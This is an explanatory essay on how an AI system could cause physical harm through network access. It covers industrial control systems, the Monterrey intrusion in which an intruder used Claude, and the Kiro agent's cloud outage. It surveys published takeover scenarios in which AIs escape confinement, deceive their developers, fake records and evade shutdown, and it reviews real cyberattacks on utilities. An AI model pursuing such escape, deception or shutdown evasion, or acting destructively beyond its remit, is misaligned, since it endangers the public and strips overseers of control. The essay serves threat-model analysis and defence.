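# How an AI system could move from digital access to physical harm

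## What has to happen between network access and physical harm?

In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to search that network. Claude found a gateway that led towards the utility's industrial controls, but attempts to log in to the gateway failed. *AI in the Breach*, an account of the case by the industrial security company Dragos, reports no evidence that the intruder got into the controls.

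Many accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) assume that an AI system with network access could go on to cause deaths or destruction in the physical world, which this intruder did not manage to do. Critics reply that isolated networks, human operators, physical safeguards and the machines' own need for upkeep stand in the way. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from engineers who protect factories and utilities, who have long asked much the same question about human attackers.

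To injure someone through a network, an intruder of either kind has to reach a computer that can affect a physical process, gain the authority to give it commands, understand the process well enough to know which commands do damage, defeat or outlast the safeguards, and cause the harm before people step in.

### A pump that fills a tank

A small water company might have one pump and one tank on a hill. The office computers that send bills and carry email are its information technology (IT), the computers and networks that handle data. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, in this case the pump.

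A sensor in the tank measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level drops to two metres and stops it at four. Some miles away, an operator watches the level on a screen and can start the pump or change the two settings from there. The software the operator uses is called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition.

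A float switch with no link to the PLC hangs just below the rim. If the water lifts the switch, it cuts power to the pump. The float switch is a safety system, meaning equipment separate from the normal controls that puts the plant into a safe state when the process goes past a limit. If the PLC breaks down or people no longer trust it, the plant can use manual operation, in which a worker drives up the hill, turns a switch to "hand" and runs the pump by watching the water.

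*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes OT, which controls the physical world, from information technology (IT), which manages data. An office can restart a frozen server, whereas a plant that runs continuously may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update. Office machines last three to five years and industrial ones often 10 to 15, so plants keep equipment that may lack encryption or even password protection. An intruder who reaches this equipment may therefore find weaker digital defences than in the office, but will also find unfamiliar machines that are set up for one site and sometimes run proprietary software.

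### From the office to the tank

The Monterrey intrusion stalled when the intruder failed to get through the gateway to the plant's controls, a server that passes data between the plant and the office. Claude had recognised what the server was within hours of the intruder's entry to the office network, although the intruder had given it no industrial background. Dragos judges that a person working by hand would usually need considerably longer.

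Some operators put industrial equipment directly on the internet, so it has no air gap (the absence of any network connection) to protect it. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) points out that an attacker can then skip the first half of the work.

Someone who can see the tank's level over the network does not necessarily have the authority to change it. In a well-run company, the operator's account can change the two settings, only an engineer's account can rewrite the PLC's program, and neither shares a password with an office account. Stouffer and colleagues recommend this kind of division. An intruder who has stolen a billing clerk's login has no authority over the pump, however much of the office network he can reach.

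An attacker who obtains the operator's authority can order the pump to start, but if the tank is half empty, this only fills it, which the PLC would have done a little later anyway. To do damage, he has to know how strong the pipe is, how fast the town uses water, what the float switch does and when anyone looks at the screen, and little of that is in the PLC. Assante and Lee build their model around this difficulty. They divide an attack on industrial controls into two stages. The first is an intrusion that looks much like ordinary espionage, and attackers often stop there because they only wanted information. In the second, the attacker develops a tool for one particular plant and tests it on similar or identical equipment before using it, which may mean buying the hardware. The gap between the stages can be long, which gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. This is one reason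 they think properly designed industrial networks are easier to defend than office networks.

How much an attacker needs to understand depends on the effect he wants. Assante and Lee rank simple disruption as far easier than making a process misbehave in a planned way, and they put an attack that leaves the option of striking again among the harder ones. But industrial equipment can be so sensitive that an intruder who only tries to find out which devices are on the network may interrupt communications or make a component fail. This kind of accident may be the more relevant risk for an AI system that explores a plant's network without understanding it, although much more would usually have to go wrong before an accidental stoppage killed anyone.

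Next, the intruder has to deal with the safeguards. The float switch on the hill can't be controlled over the network, so he must either get at it some other way or look for a harm it doesn't guard against. For example, it keeps the tank from overflowing but not from running empty. He might also wait, since stopping the pump for an hour hurts nobody while the tank has a reserve, but stopping it for a week could. Stouffer and colleagues describe how engineers historically kept real safety systems physically and logically separate too, while some modern designs let the safety system and the normal controls communicate, or combine them in one device. Assante and Lee regard a shared network for both as a serious mistake, since it saves the attacker much of the effort and gives the defenders less opportunity to catch him.

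The attacker must then cause harm before people can intervene. If an operator sees the level in a water tank fall, they can phone a colleague, who drives up the hill to the tank. An attacker can delay this by feeding false readings to the operator's screen so that everything looks normal. How much time people have depends mostly on the physical process. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times for control loops that range from milliseconds to minutes. Nobody can intervene within a millisecond, but a water tank allows hours. It therefore makes little sense to ask in general whether "a human in the loop" would stop an attack.

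### Where software enters the control loop

The pump and its sensor form a control loop. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a paper that takes its ideas partly from engineering and partly from management theory, describe such a loop as three functions that repeat in order:

- sensing, which takes in information about the surroundings, including what the last action changed;
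- decision-making, which turns that information into a choice of action;
- intervention, which carries the action out.

On the hill, the sensor measures the level, and the PLC uses that reading to control the pump, which changes the level. In a slower loop around this one, the operator reads the screen, thinks, and changes a setting.

Software can enter the loop at any of its functions. A PLC that is working properly will still make the wrong choice if its reading is false. It will also make the wrong choice from a true reading if someone has altered its program. A command sent directly to the pump requires neither a false reading nor an altered program. Chin and colleagues' example of intervention is Stuxnet, malicious software that took over the system controlling the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and physically damaged them. There is no indication that AI had any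 part in building Stuxnet, but the case shows that software alone can carry out the last function of a loop, the one that acts on physical equipment.

AI already performs all three functions in various fields. Chin and colleagues mention systems that predict when industrial equipment will need maintenance (sensing), systems that approve loans (deciding) and warehouse robots (intervening). In a self-driving car, AI performs all three functions together.

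The paper also sets conditions for a loop to achieve anything, and these apply to an intruder as much as to an owner. One is that whoever decides needs a good model of the thing being controlled, a result that the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. This is the same requirement to understand the process, but derived from theory instead of incident reports. Another is that the equipment needs enough capacity. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system that lacks the power to keep a room warm in a blizzard, whatever the thermostat is set to. Capacity also limits an intruder, who cannot use a pump to burst a pipe if the pump cannot produce enough pressure. Engineers fix that limit when they buy the equipment, and it varies enormously between a village pump and a chemical reactor.

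A broken control loop does not necessarily injure anyone, either. In the same paper's example, a faulty thermostat does not automatically freeze the people in the building.

### Four routes to a physical effect

Everything so far concerned **connected machinery**, where software controls equipment that is already in place. A system that exists only as software can also affect the physical world in three other ways.

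An AI system could act through **people**. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that influences how its trucks are driven by setting rules and offering drivers a bonus. An AI system that can write messages and make payments could, in principle, influence people in the same way. A firewall around a pump's controls does little to stop the system from asking someone with a key to the pump house to act for it, but that person can refuse, ask questions or call the police.

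The AI could act through **robots**, which can carry out the physical steps without a person. It would need suitable machines in the right place, and someone or something to repair and power them afterwards.

Or it could use **authority that institutions hand over**, without breaking in. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies from six other countries, lists where AI is or might be used at each layer of a plant. Some modern PLCs run small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies or balance loads. Further up, models search SCADA data for early signs of a fault and recommend actions to operators. Large language models such as Claude typically sit higher still, in the business networks, though they may work on data from the plant.

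Most of these systems advise rather than command, but that distinction is less firm than it sounds. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant. Someone has tampered with the documents the assistant draws on, and it recommends an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally correct. The operator, who is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, accepts the recommendation, although the decision is formally still the operator's. Similarly, if the water company's operator accepts every setting an assistant proposes, the assistant in effect runs the pump, and the first two obstacles, reaching the controls and gaining authority over them, are gone.

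Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The agent had the permissions it needed to do this. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon's engineers were able to restore the service, but not every physical process can be restored.

Giving an AI system authority over equipment also weakens the defence on site, where workers can switch to manual control. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A worker might then be able to switch to manual control but not know what to look for.

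### Misuse and loss of control

In Monterrey, a person broke into the network and put Claude to work. This is misuse, in which a human attacker uses AI to get something they want. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between misuse, loss of control, organisational failure and reckless deployment under competition. They treat the transfer of authority as a separate path, but add that delegation alone proves little as long as people can take the authority back. They also insist that evidence for one step of a path does not establish the other steps.

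Some lessons from human misuse of AI also apply to an AI acting on its own. If Claude can recognise an industrial gateway for a thief, it has that skill no matter who or what directs it. Defences carry over too, since a login that withstands automated guessing does so regardless of who or what started the guessing.

A human attacker's aim does not carry over so easily to an AI. NSA's *How Cyber Actors Compromise OT/ICS and How to Defend Against It* (2022) announced an advisory by the US National Security Agency and CISA on the steps attackers commonly follow. In ExecutiveGov's summary (2022), attackers first choose an intended effect and a target, then gather intelligence, develop tools and gain access. A human attacker starts with an aim, money, perhaps a workshop with test equipment, and the persistence to try again after a failure. An AI that nobody directs would have to form the aim or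 cause the damage by accident, find the resources, and keep its developer from switching it off in the meantime.

Dragos reports that the Monterrey intruder had no previous interest in industrial controls and that Claude singled out the gateway as a valuable target. Claude therefore did some of the choosing, but within an operation that a person had started and wanted to succeed. Dragos also states that its investigations of real attacks have not found AI compromising infrastructure autonomously, and that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

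Evidence from misuse can also understate the risk. Human attackers have to steal access, and much of the defence assumes they do. An AI system that a utility has installed already has a valid account inside the network, and it can do damage without any intent to, as Kiro did. A threat model, meaning a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and against which defences, will therefore be quite different for such a system than for an outsider planning an attack.

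## Do accounts of losing control of AI explain the physical step?

The best-known accounts of losing control of AI, by philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, rarely explain what equipment an AI would use to cause physical harm. They suppose AI systems that are far more capable or far more numerous than people, and ask who would win a conflict. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual argument step by step ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). The physical step appears there as the premise that badly motivated superhuman systems, on the scale likely to exist, would be able to take control of the future from humans.

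The main accounts differ in how much support they give that premise. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) rely mostly on an AI that gains physical power by inventing new technology. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies on the number of AIs, and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) relies on governments that let AI run the factories.

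### Inventing a way to act

Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He says it would have "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, these include improving AI itself, hacking, manipulating people, getting rich, planning better than any human opponent, and developing weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet stronger than human armies.

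Bostrom's takeover story has four stages. Researchers build an AI that still needs their help to improve. The AI then becomes better at improving itself than they are. It prepares in secret, and if its makers have confined it, it gets out by hacking or persuasion. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes openly. The physical step happens during the secret preparation. In one version, the AI designs a first product of molecular nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) and has a laboratory and an unsuspecting helper make it. That product then builds the rest. Bostrom also mentions quieter possibilities, such as hijacking political processes or hacking existing weapons.

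Bostrom's account includes both people and connected machinery, but it relies mostly on the AI's invention, which he does not describe in detail. He does not explain how the AI would find out whether its design works before relying on it, and he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better than his examples. Most of the book concerns how superintelligence might arrive, what it would want and how people might control it. The missing detail is not a sign of carelessness, as Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject.

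Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story in their book about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, collects money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic. They address the physical step more directly in the book's online supplement, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They call it "a failure of imagination" to believe that an AI is stuck in a box. They say an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or ask them for help, and could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could also take over robots, or companies might put it in charge of whole fleets of them. They think it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

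That answer covers all four routes (connected machinery, people, robots and handed-over authority) in about a page. Some of the evidence is real but small. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade. This shows that false text can move a crowd, although nobody was directing this one towards a goal. The laboratory, which matters most if robots are unnecessary, gets one sentence. Nobody should publish instructions for such a plan, but an author can explain roughly what equipment it needs, how long it takes and who would be likely to notice.

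### Outnumbering people, or receiving the factories

Karnofsky asks only whether AIs could defeat humanity if, for some reason, they joined forces against it. He assumes they have no bodies and roughly human skills, not superintelligence. He estimates how many there could be using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so if the first AI able to do any remote job arrived around 2036, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers, and work out how to run more copies on the same hardware.

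An appendix to the essay discusses where the copies would go. They would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can operate servers and factories without people shutting them down. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the AIs might stay on their developer's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory, or make a deal with a government. From there they would build military equipment in overwhelming amounts, break into computer systems around the world, develop weapons, or do all three.

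Karnofsky says a good deal more than Bostrom about people and property, but he says little about production. To get from a rented building to a force that can defeat every army on Earth, the AIs would need factories, suppliers and a workforce, which he mentions only in general terms. He admits that the appendix is speculative and says his concern does not depend on any one route. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* tries to turn the essay into a story set in that year and reports that this was difficult. It tentatively concludes that Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AIs nominally do research until they turn on their employer, leaves out the likely geopolitics and messiness.

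*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes in more detail how the machines get built. It is a dated scenario with two endings. In the worse one, the United States and China race each other, and each government comes to trust its AI as an adviser. Both set up special economic zones where robots build more robots, because neither dares to fall behind. The American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal. By 2030 the robot economy can run without people, and the AI kills them with biological weapons and hunts down survivors with drones. The AI therefore gains physical power first through authority that institutions hand over, then through robots. *AI 2027* supports the pace of construction with estimates of how fast car factories could switch to making robots. It relies on the AI's superior intelligence to explain how the robots are designed, how the two governments are persuaded,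 and how the weapons are made.

None of these accounts depends on an AI breaking into a water company or a power station. The AI hacks mostly to get servers, money and secrecy, and sometimes to get existing weapons. Even perfect defences around industrial controls would therefore not prevent most of the harms these accounts describe, though they would still matter a great deal for preventing smaller harms.

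### Does intelligence bring physical power?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has disputed this literature for more than a decade. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported his early reply to Bostrom, which gave five reasons not to worry, beginning with the claim that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power. In a 2023 essay for his newsletter *Understanding AI*, Lee argued that intelligence helps someone who wants to take over the world, but so do manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start without any of these.

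Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) between a system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They want policy to focus on power. Milton Mueller goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If AGI is an illusion, there is no need to explain how it would take control of a factory, but the risk from narrower systems remains because an AI does not have to be general to damage a pump.

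People who worry about takeover often cite the European conquest of the Americas as an example of a more capable group overwhelming a less capable one. Lee thinks the example supports his argument. The Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they met, but they brought diseases, guns and cannon. Without modern tools, he argues, they would have needed decades to make such weapons from scratch.

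Karnofsky's own analogy meets the objection better. It describes a population about as large as humanity, highly skilled and growing fast, that lives on another planet and tries to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried, and that seems right. Plenty of people already earn money remotely and spend it on work done in cities they never visit, so a body is not necessary for physical influence.

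But the analogy makes the AIs seem less dependent on humans than they are, which Karnofsky does not mention. We could not reach the people on the other planet, and they would grow their own food, whereas his AIs run on human-owned computers and human-supplied electricity. The analogy makes the threat easier to take seriously, but it does not show how much physical influence an AI could buy before somebody stopped it. Lee can accept that an AI could buy some and still ask how much.

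### How much can thinking replace experiment?

Lee argues that an AI trying to make up for its lack of physical power by inventing something would need physical work too. A million AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, would finish designing a rocket long before a human team. But somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and fast thinking speeds up those steps much less. A simulation can replace some tests, but every simulation simplifies, and engineers have to compare it with a real test to find out whether they simplified the right things. A supplier may also deliver a part that does not match its specification. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about AI in general, argue that developers have to collect real-world experience in fields where errors are dangerous, and that this limits how fast they can go.

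Some knowledge has also never been written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know unwritten details, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

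Cotra suggests that companies may already have trained AI on this kind of knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also suggests that an AI with enough general ability could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. *The AI industrial explosion* makes a similar argument about machinery: a person can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and an AI could learn in much the same way. It argues that the hardest case is work that needs dexterity and fast, fine control of force, because the large models that supply the judgement are too slow to guide the movement.

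A stronger reply is that engineers often get new things right the first time. Builders don't need trial skyscrapers, because they know enough about steel, concrete and wind to design a tower that has never existed before. An AI that has learned from engineering records could presumably do the same. It could still run some tests, provided they were few enough, or enough of them ran in parallel, to finish before people reacted.

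This works where the records are extensive. Records of tall buildings go back more than a century and include the failures. There are hardly any records for molecular machines that can build other machines, so Lee's objection is much stronger against Bostrom's nanotechnology than against the converted car factories of *AI 2027*. Secrecy makes the difference larger, because a company that fails five times with a new product can try again in public, whereas an AI hiding from its developers may give itself away with its first failure. Cotra also concedes that experiments are necessary, since her account includes trial and error. She and Lee disagree about how many are needed and how quickly a much more intelligent system could get through them.

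### Can people switch it off?

People can enter the building that houses an AI's computers and cut the power. Karnofsky accepts that this makes it harder for AIs to take over, but he thinks a large population of them would still find a way to become safe from shutdown, most likely with the help of human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe more exactly when an off switch works. People have to notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. This is often practical for a single model on known computers, and they call the off switch an effective safeguard in that case. It gets harder if several organisations each run part of the system, or if hospitals and payments rely on it. Switching off an AI also does not undo what people or other machines have already done in response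 to its output.

There is already a mild example of reluctance to shut down an AI. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when OpenAI turned off its model GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that researchers at the company were surprised. The model had only flattered users and had not tried to recruit them. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The episode shows that a shutdown can be unpopular, but not that a company would give way in an emergency. OpenAI was able to turn the model off throughout.

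Karnofsky's suggestion of a secret headquarters doesn't explain how an AI would first gain a foothold in the physical world, because setting one up already requires somebody to sign a lease, install the machines and pay for electricity. His other suggestion, that AIs could fake the records on a company's own servers, is easier to believe because it needs only digital access. But AIs hiding there would still be running on machines in the company's building, and everything they did would depend on nobody looking closely at what those machines were doing.

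### Who would let it build an army?

Lee has tried to follow Karnofsky's plan through in detail, supposing that an AI with a trillion dollars and virtual labour equal to a million workers tries to build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He argues that a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and learn what it is for. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. On an uninhabited island, the AI would first need a port and an airport, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make a lot of small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment. Lee accepts that a superintelligence might think of something he cannot, but he doubts that anyone other than a state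 could build a leading military without being stopped.

Academic writing on existential risk has not done much better than the popular accounts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, social agency, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched two databases in September 2024, so their review could not include *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They also deliberately excluded blogs and books, although they note that most of the debate takes place there. Still, their review suggests that the critics' examples are not unusual.

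The best answer to Lee is that the AI may not have to hide the factory, because people will build it. Karnofsky expects this by default. In his account, companies create enormous numbers of AIs because they are profitable, and over time put them in charge of cars, robots and perhaps military aircraft, while the AIs mostly behave well and wait. In *AI 2027*, the governments themselves remove the permit requirements. A robot factory then has a licence, suppliers and an army as its customer. A worker could report it, but the authorities already know about it because they ordered it.

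Lee largely agrees with this conditional claim. He thinks people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he concludes that they should keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that institutions would hand over so much so quickly. They expect a system to have to prove itself in less important jobs first, and they rely on restricted permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, which do not depend on the AI having good aims. An AI that behaves well only until the stakes are high enough could pass such trials, but it would have to pass every one of them, in many organisations with different rules.

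By this point the disagreement is mostly about how governments and companies will behave, and no longer about what intelligence can do, but the two are closely connected. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, one participant pointed out that taking control of people needs many of the skills used to run a multinational corporation, including research, engineering, security and managing large organisations, and that businesses will want AIs with exactly these skills. Another replied that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best in all of them, which is extremely unlikely for a human. The comparison with humans is not very reassuring, because a company can train one model on all these subjects, while a person has only one lifetime to learn them.

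*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes the risk of extinction seriously and describes a scenario in which an AI takes over one country and builds its robots there. According to the paper, the plan's weak point is the construction period, when the AI's country is most vulnerable to outside attack, so the AI would have to build quickly and, at first, invisibly.

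### Predicting the winner without the moves

When critics ask exactly how an AI would win, many defenders use an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would be as good himself, but he can be almost certain that he will lose. These defenders argue that people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without being able to name its plan, and that any plan they do name is probably worse than the one it would choose.

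Chess players have Elo ratings, on which every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. That gap of about 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1. In November 2020 a weaker program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down. The essay also argues that Stockfish wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human. An AI could likewise be worse than people at some things and still beat them.

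The chess argument does show that it is unfair to expect a forecaster to predict each step of a more capable opponent. Even if one imagined plan would fail, others might work.

The comparison with chess is a weaker answer to someone who asks for a mechanism. People trust a chess rating because it rests on many games played under the same rules and from the same starting position, and there is no such record of conflicts between AIs and humanity. The starting position also matters. Without its queen, Stockfish could not reliably beat an amateur who tested this, so its overwhelming advantage in skill did not make up for losing that much material. Developers later trained another program, Leela, specifically to play without a queen, and it plays such games well enough to beat grandmasters. This gives Lee's critics some support, because it shows how badly people can underestimate what skill can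 overcome. But Leela could practise on as many games as its developers wanted, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would have to succeed on roughly its first attempt, knowing only some of the rules.

A stronger player is still partly predictable. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses great confidence that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would beat all the world's grandmasters playing together, and says that even the smartest people cannot understand some of its moves. Yet in training AlphaZero rediscovered many of the openings that humans had played for generations. People could not have predicted its individual moves, but they already knew a fair amount about the kinds of position it would aim for.

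In chess, a lone king cannot give checkmate, however good the player is. An AI is likewise limited by the resources it has. Critics who ask for a mechanism can ask which accounts, how much money, which machines and which people the AI has, and how it would get the ones it lacks, without asking for its exact moves. A forecaster can answer these questions without being as clever as the AI.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares all name several paths to physical harm, and an AI that cannot get one helper or server may find another. A sceptical column in Scientific American is therefore not decisive when it objects that every doomsday scenario is a long series of ifs, and that a failure at any one of them would prevent the disaster. The column quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, whose 2014 list of ifs starts with building human-equivalent AI. However, extra paths add less risk than they seem to if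 they share a weak point. Nearly everything in these accounts requires a long period in which people either do not notice what the AI is doing or do not object. If someone looks closely and objects during that period, many of the paths are blocked at once.

### Access as a separate condition

Sienicki and Sienicki, whose paper appeared in October 2026, build this question into their analysis. For a system that acts on its own, they write the relationship as

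capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action.

Capability is what the system can do at a given task. Autonomy is how far it can choose and carry out steps without approval. Access is a channel through which it can affect something outside itself, such as a software tool, an organisation's procedures, or a person who acts on what it writes. The plus signs stand for a combination rather than a sum, and the arrow leads only to a potential, since safeguards may still stop the action. The paper also adds persistence, which is how long the activity continues, and strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them. It does not treat any of these factors as necessary for every disaster. One brief action can be enough, and a system with little autonomy can help a person who means harm.

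A model's access does not depend on its capability, so the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. In Monterrey, Claude had the capability but not the access, whereas Kiro, the agent behind the Amazon outage, had the access from the start and needed no special ability. No one could have predicted from a benchmark score which of the two would cause an outage.

Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in effect argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would get whatever access it needs by hacking or persuasion. In *AI 2027*, governments supply much of the access, and Karnofsky uses both explanations. His critics tend to write as if an AI would have to manage with the access it started with. The failure-mode paper supports neither extreme. It denies that cognitive ability automatically confers physical, economic or political power, but it also warns that access changes.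 Operators give a useful system a larger role, and some deployments may let it obtain more resources, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of its later ones.

The paper gives no numerical estimates and doesn't establish how strongly capability and access affect each other. An AI that is better at hacking will get into more places, but how many more depends on who defends them and how. Researchers therefore have to study this relationship separately for a water utility, a missile force and a person with a key to the pump house.

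## What physical damage have cyberattacks done so far?

Cyberattacks have blacked out parts of Ukraine, caused flooding at American water utilities and spoiled food in hundreds of French supermarkets. As far as public reports show, none of the attacks described here killed anyone. A few broke equipment, but in most cases people restored service within hours or days, often by working the controls by hand.

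### Generators, grids and a safety system

The clearest proof that network commands can destroy heavy machinery is the Aurora test of March 2007. Engineers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that switched a 27-ton diesel generator's grid connection off and on, timed to put violent strain on its shaft. The generator shook, smoked and broke down within minutes. The engineers knew exactly how the machine was built and no operator was trying to stop them, so they avoided most of the obstacles an intruder would face. Switching to manual operation would not have restored the generator, however. A utility has to repair or replace a wrecked machine, which can take many months for the largest ones.

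The attackers who struck Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 cut the power without wrecking generators. They broke into three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. Hammer, a blogger who has reviewed official reports on such incidents, writes that about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Crews restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also disabled some of the devices that connect control rooms to substations, and the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Customers still had electricity during that time because workers could run the affected substations on site.

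A second attack, in December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour, a smaller outage than the first. In 2019, Dragos argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that crews restoring power might damage the grid. If so, the attackers intended to cause lasting damage but failed.

The Triton attack came closest to a disaster. In 2017, attackers installed malicious software on the safety system that protected a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia from explosions and toxic gas releases. In August, some of the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. Nobody was hurt. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. They had evidently studied the equipment for a long time, but their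 software still didn't work as they wanted.

### Small water utilities and Polish energy sites

The next attackers needed far less skill. In November 2023 the message "You have been hacked" appeared on the screen of a PLC at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which supplies two townships. The device was connected to the internet and, according to Hammer, still had its factory password. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) reports, without naming the town, that the water authority immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation, with no known risk to the drinking water. The attack was part of a campaign that compromised at least 75 devices, which US agencies attribute to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

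In January 2024, a pro-Russian group tampered with pumps and alarms at two water facilities in Texas, one of them in the town of Muleshoe. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), a summary from the US government's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), reports that the pumps ran past their shutoff level and overfilled the storage tanks. In Muleshoe, the overflow lasted about 30 to 45 minutes before staff switched to manual control. An independent float switch can prevent this kind of overflow, and CTIIC recommends that utilities install such safety systems.

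A cyberattack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 broke equipment. According to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the attacker got into renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company through vulnerable internet-facing devices. The attacker then ran data-erasing software and damaged remote terminal units, which connect field equipment to a distant control room. The renewable plants kept generating, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them as designed. The attack left the turbines and panels intact, and the control equipment it damaged is much cheaper to replace. But a grid operator that cannot monitor or control part of its supply will find it harder to deal with the next fault.

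### American water in 2026

By March 2026, Iranian-affiliated attackers were targeting American industrial controllers again. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes disruption at local government, water and energy organisations, some of which lost money. The attackers changed what operators saw on their screens and altered the programs on the controllers. At one site, the altered program still performed its normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, which let systems enter unsafe conditions without warning operators. This is much more serious than putting a message on a screen, though the agencies do not report that an accident followed.

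A larger and cruder wave of attacks began on 26 July. In Minnesota it hit more than 30 municipal water systems over two days and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning issued on 30 July, reported attacks on utilities in at least seven states. The intruders had changed passwords and network addresses, which stopped operators from monitoring their equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Some places lost water pressure and others flooded.

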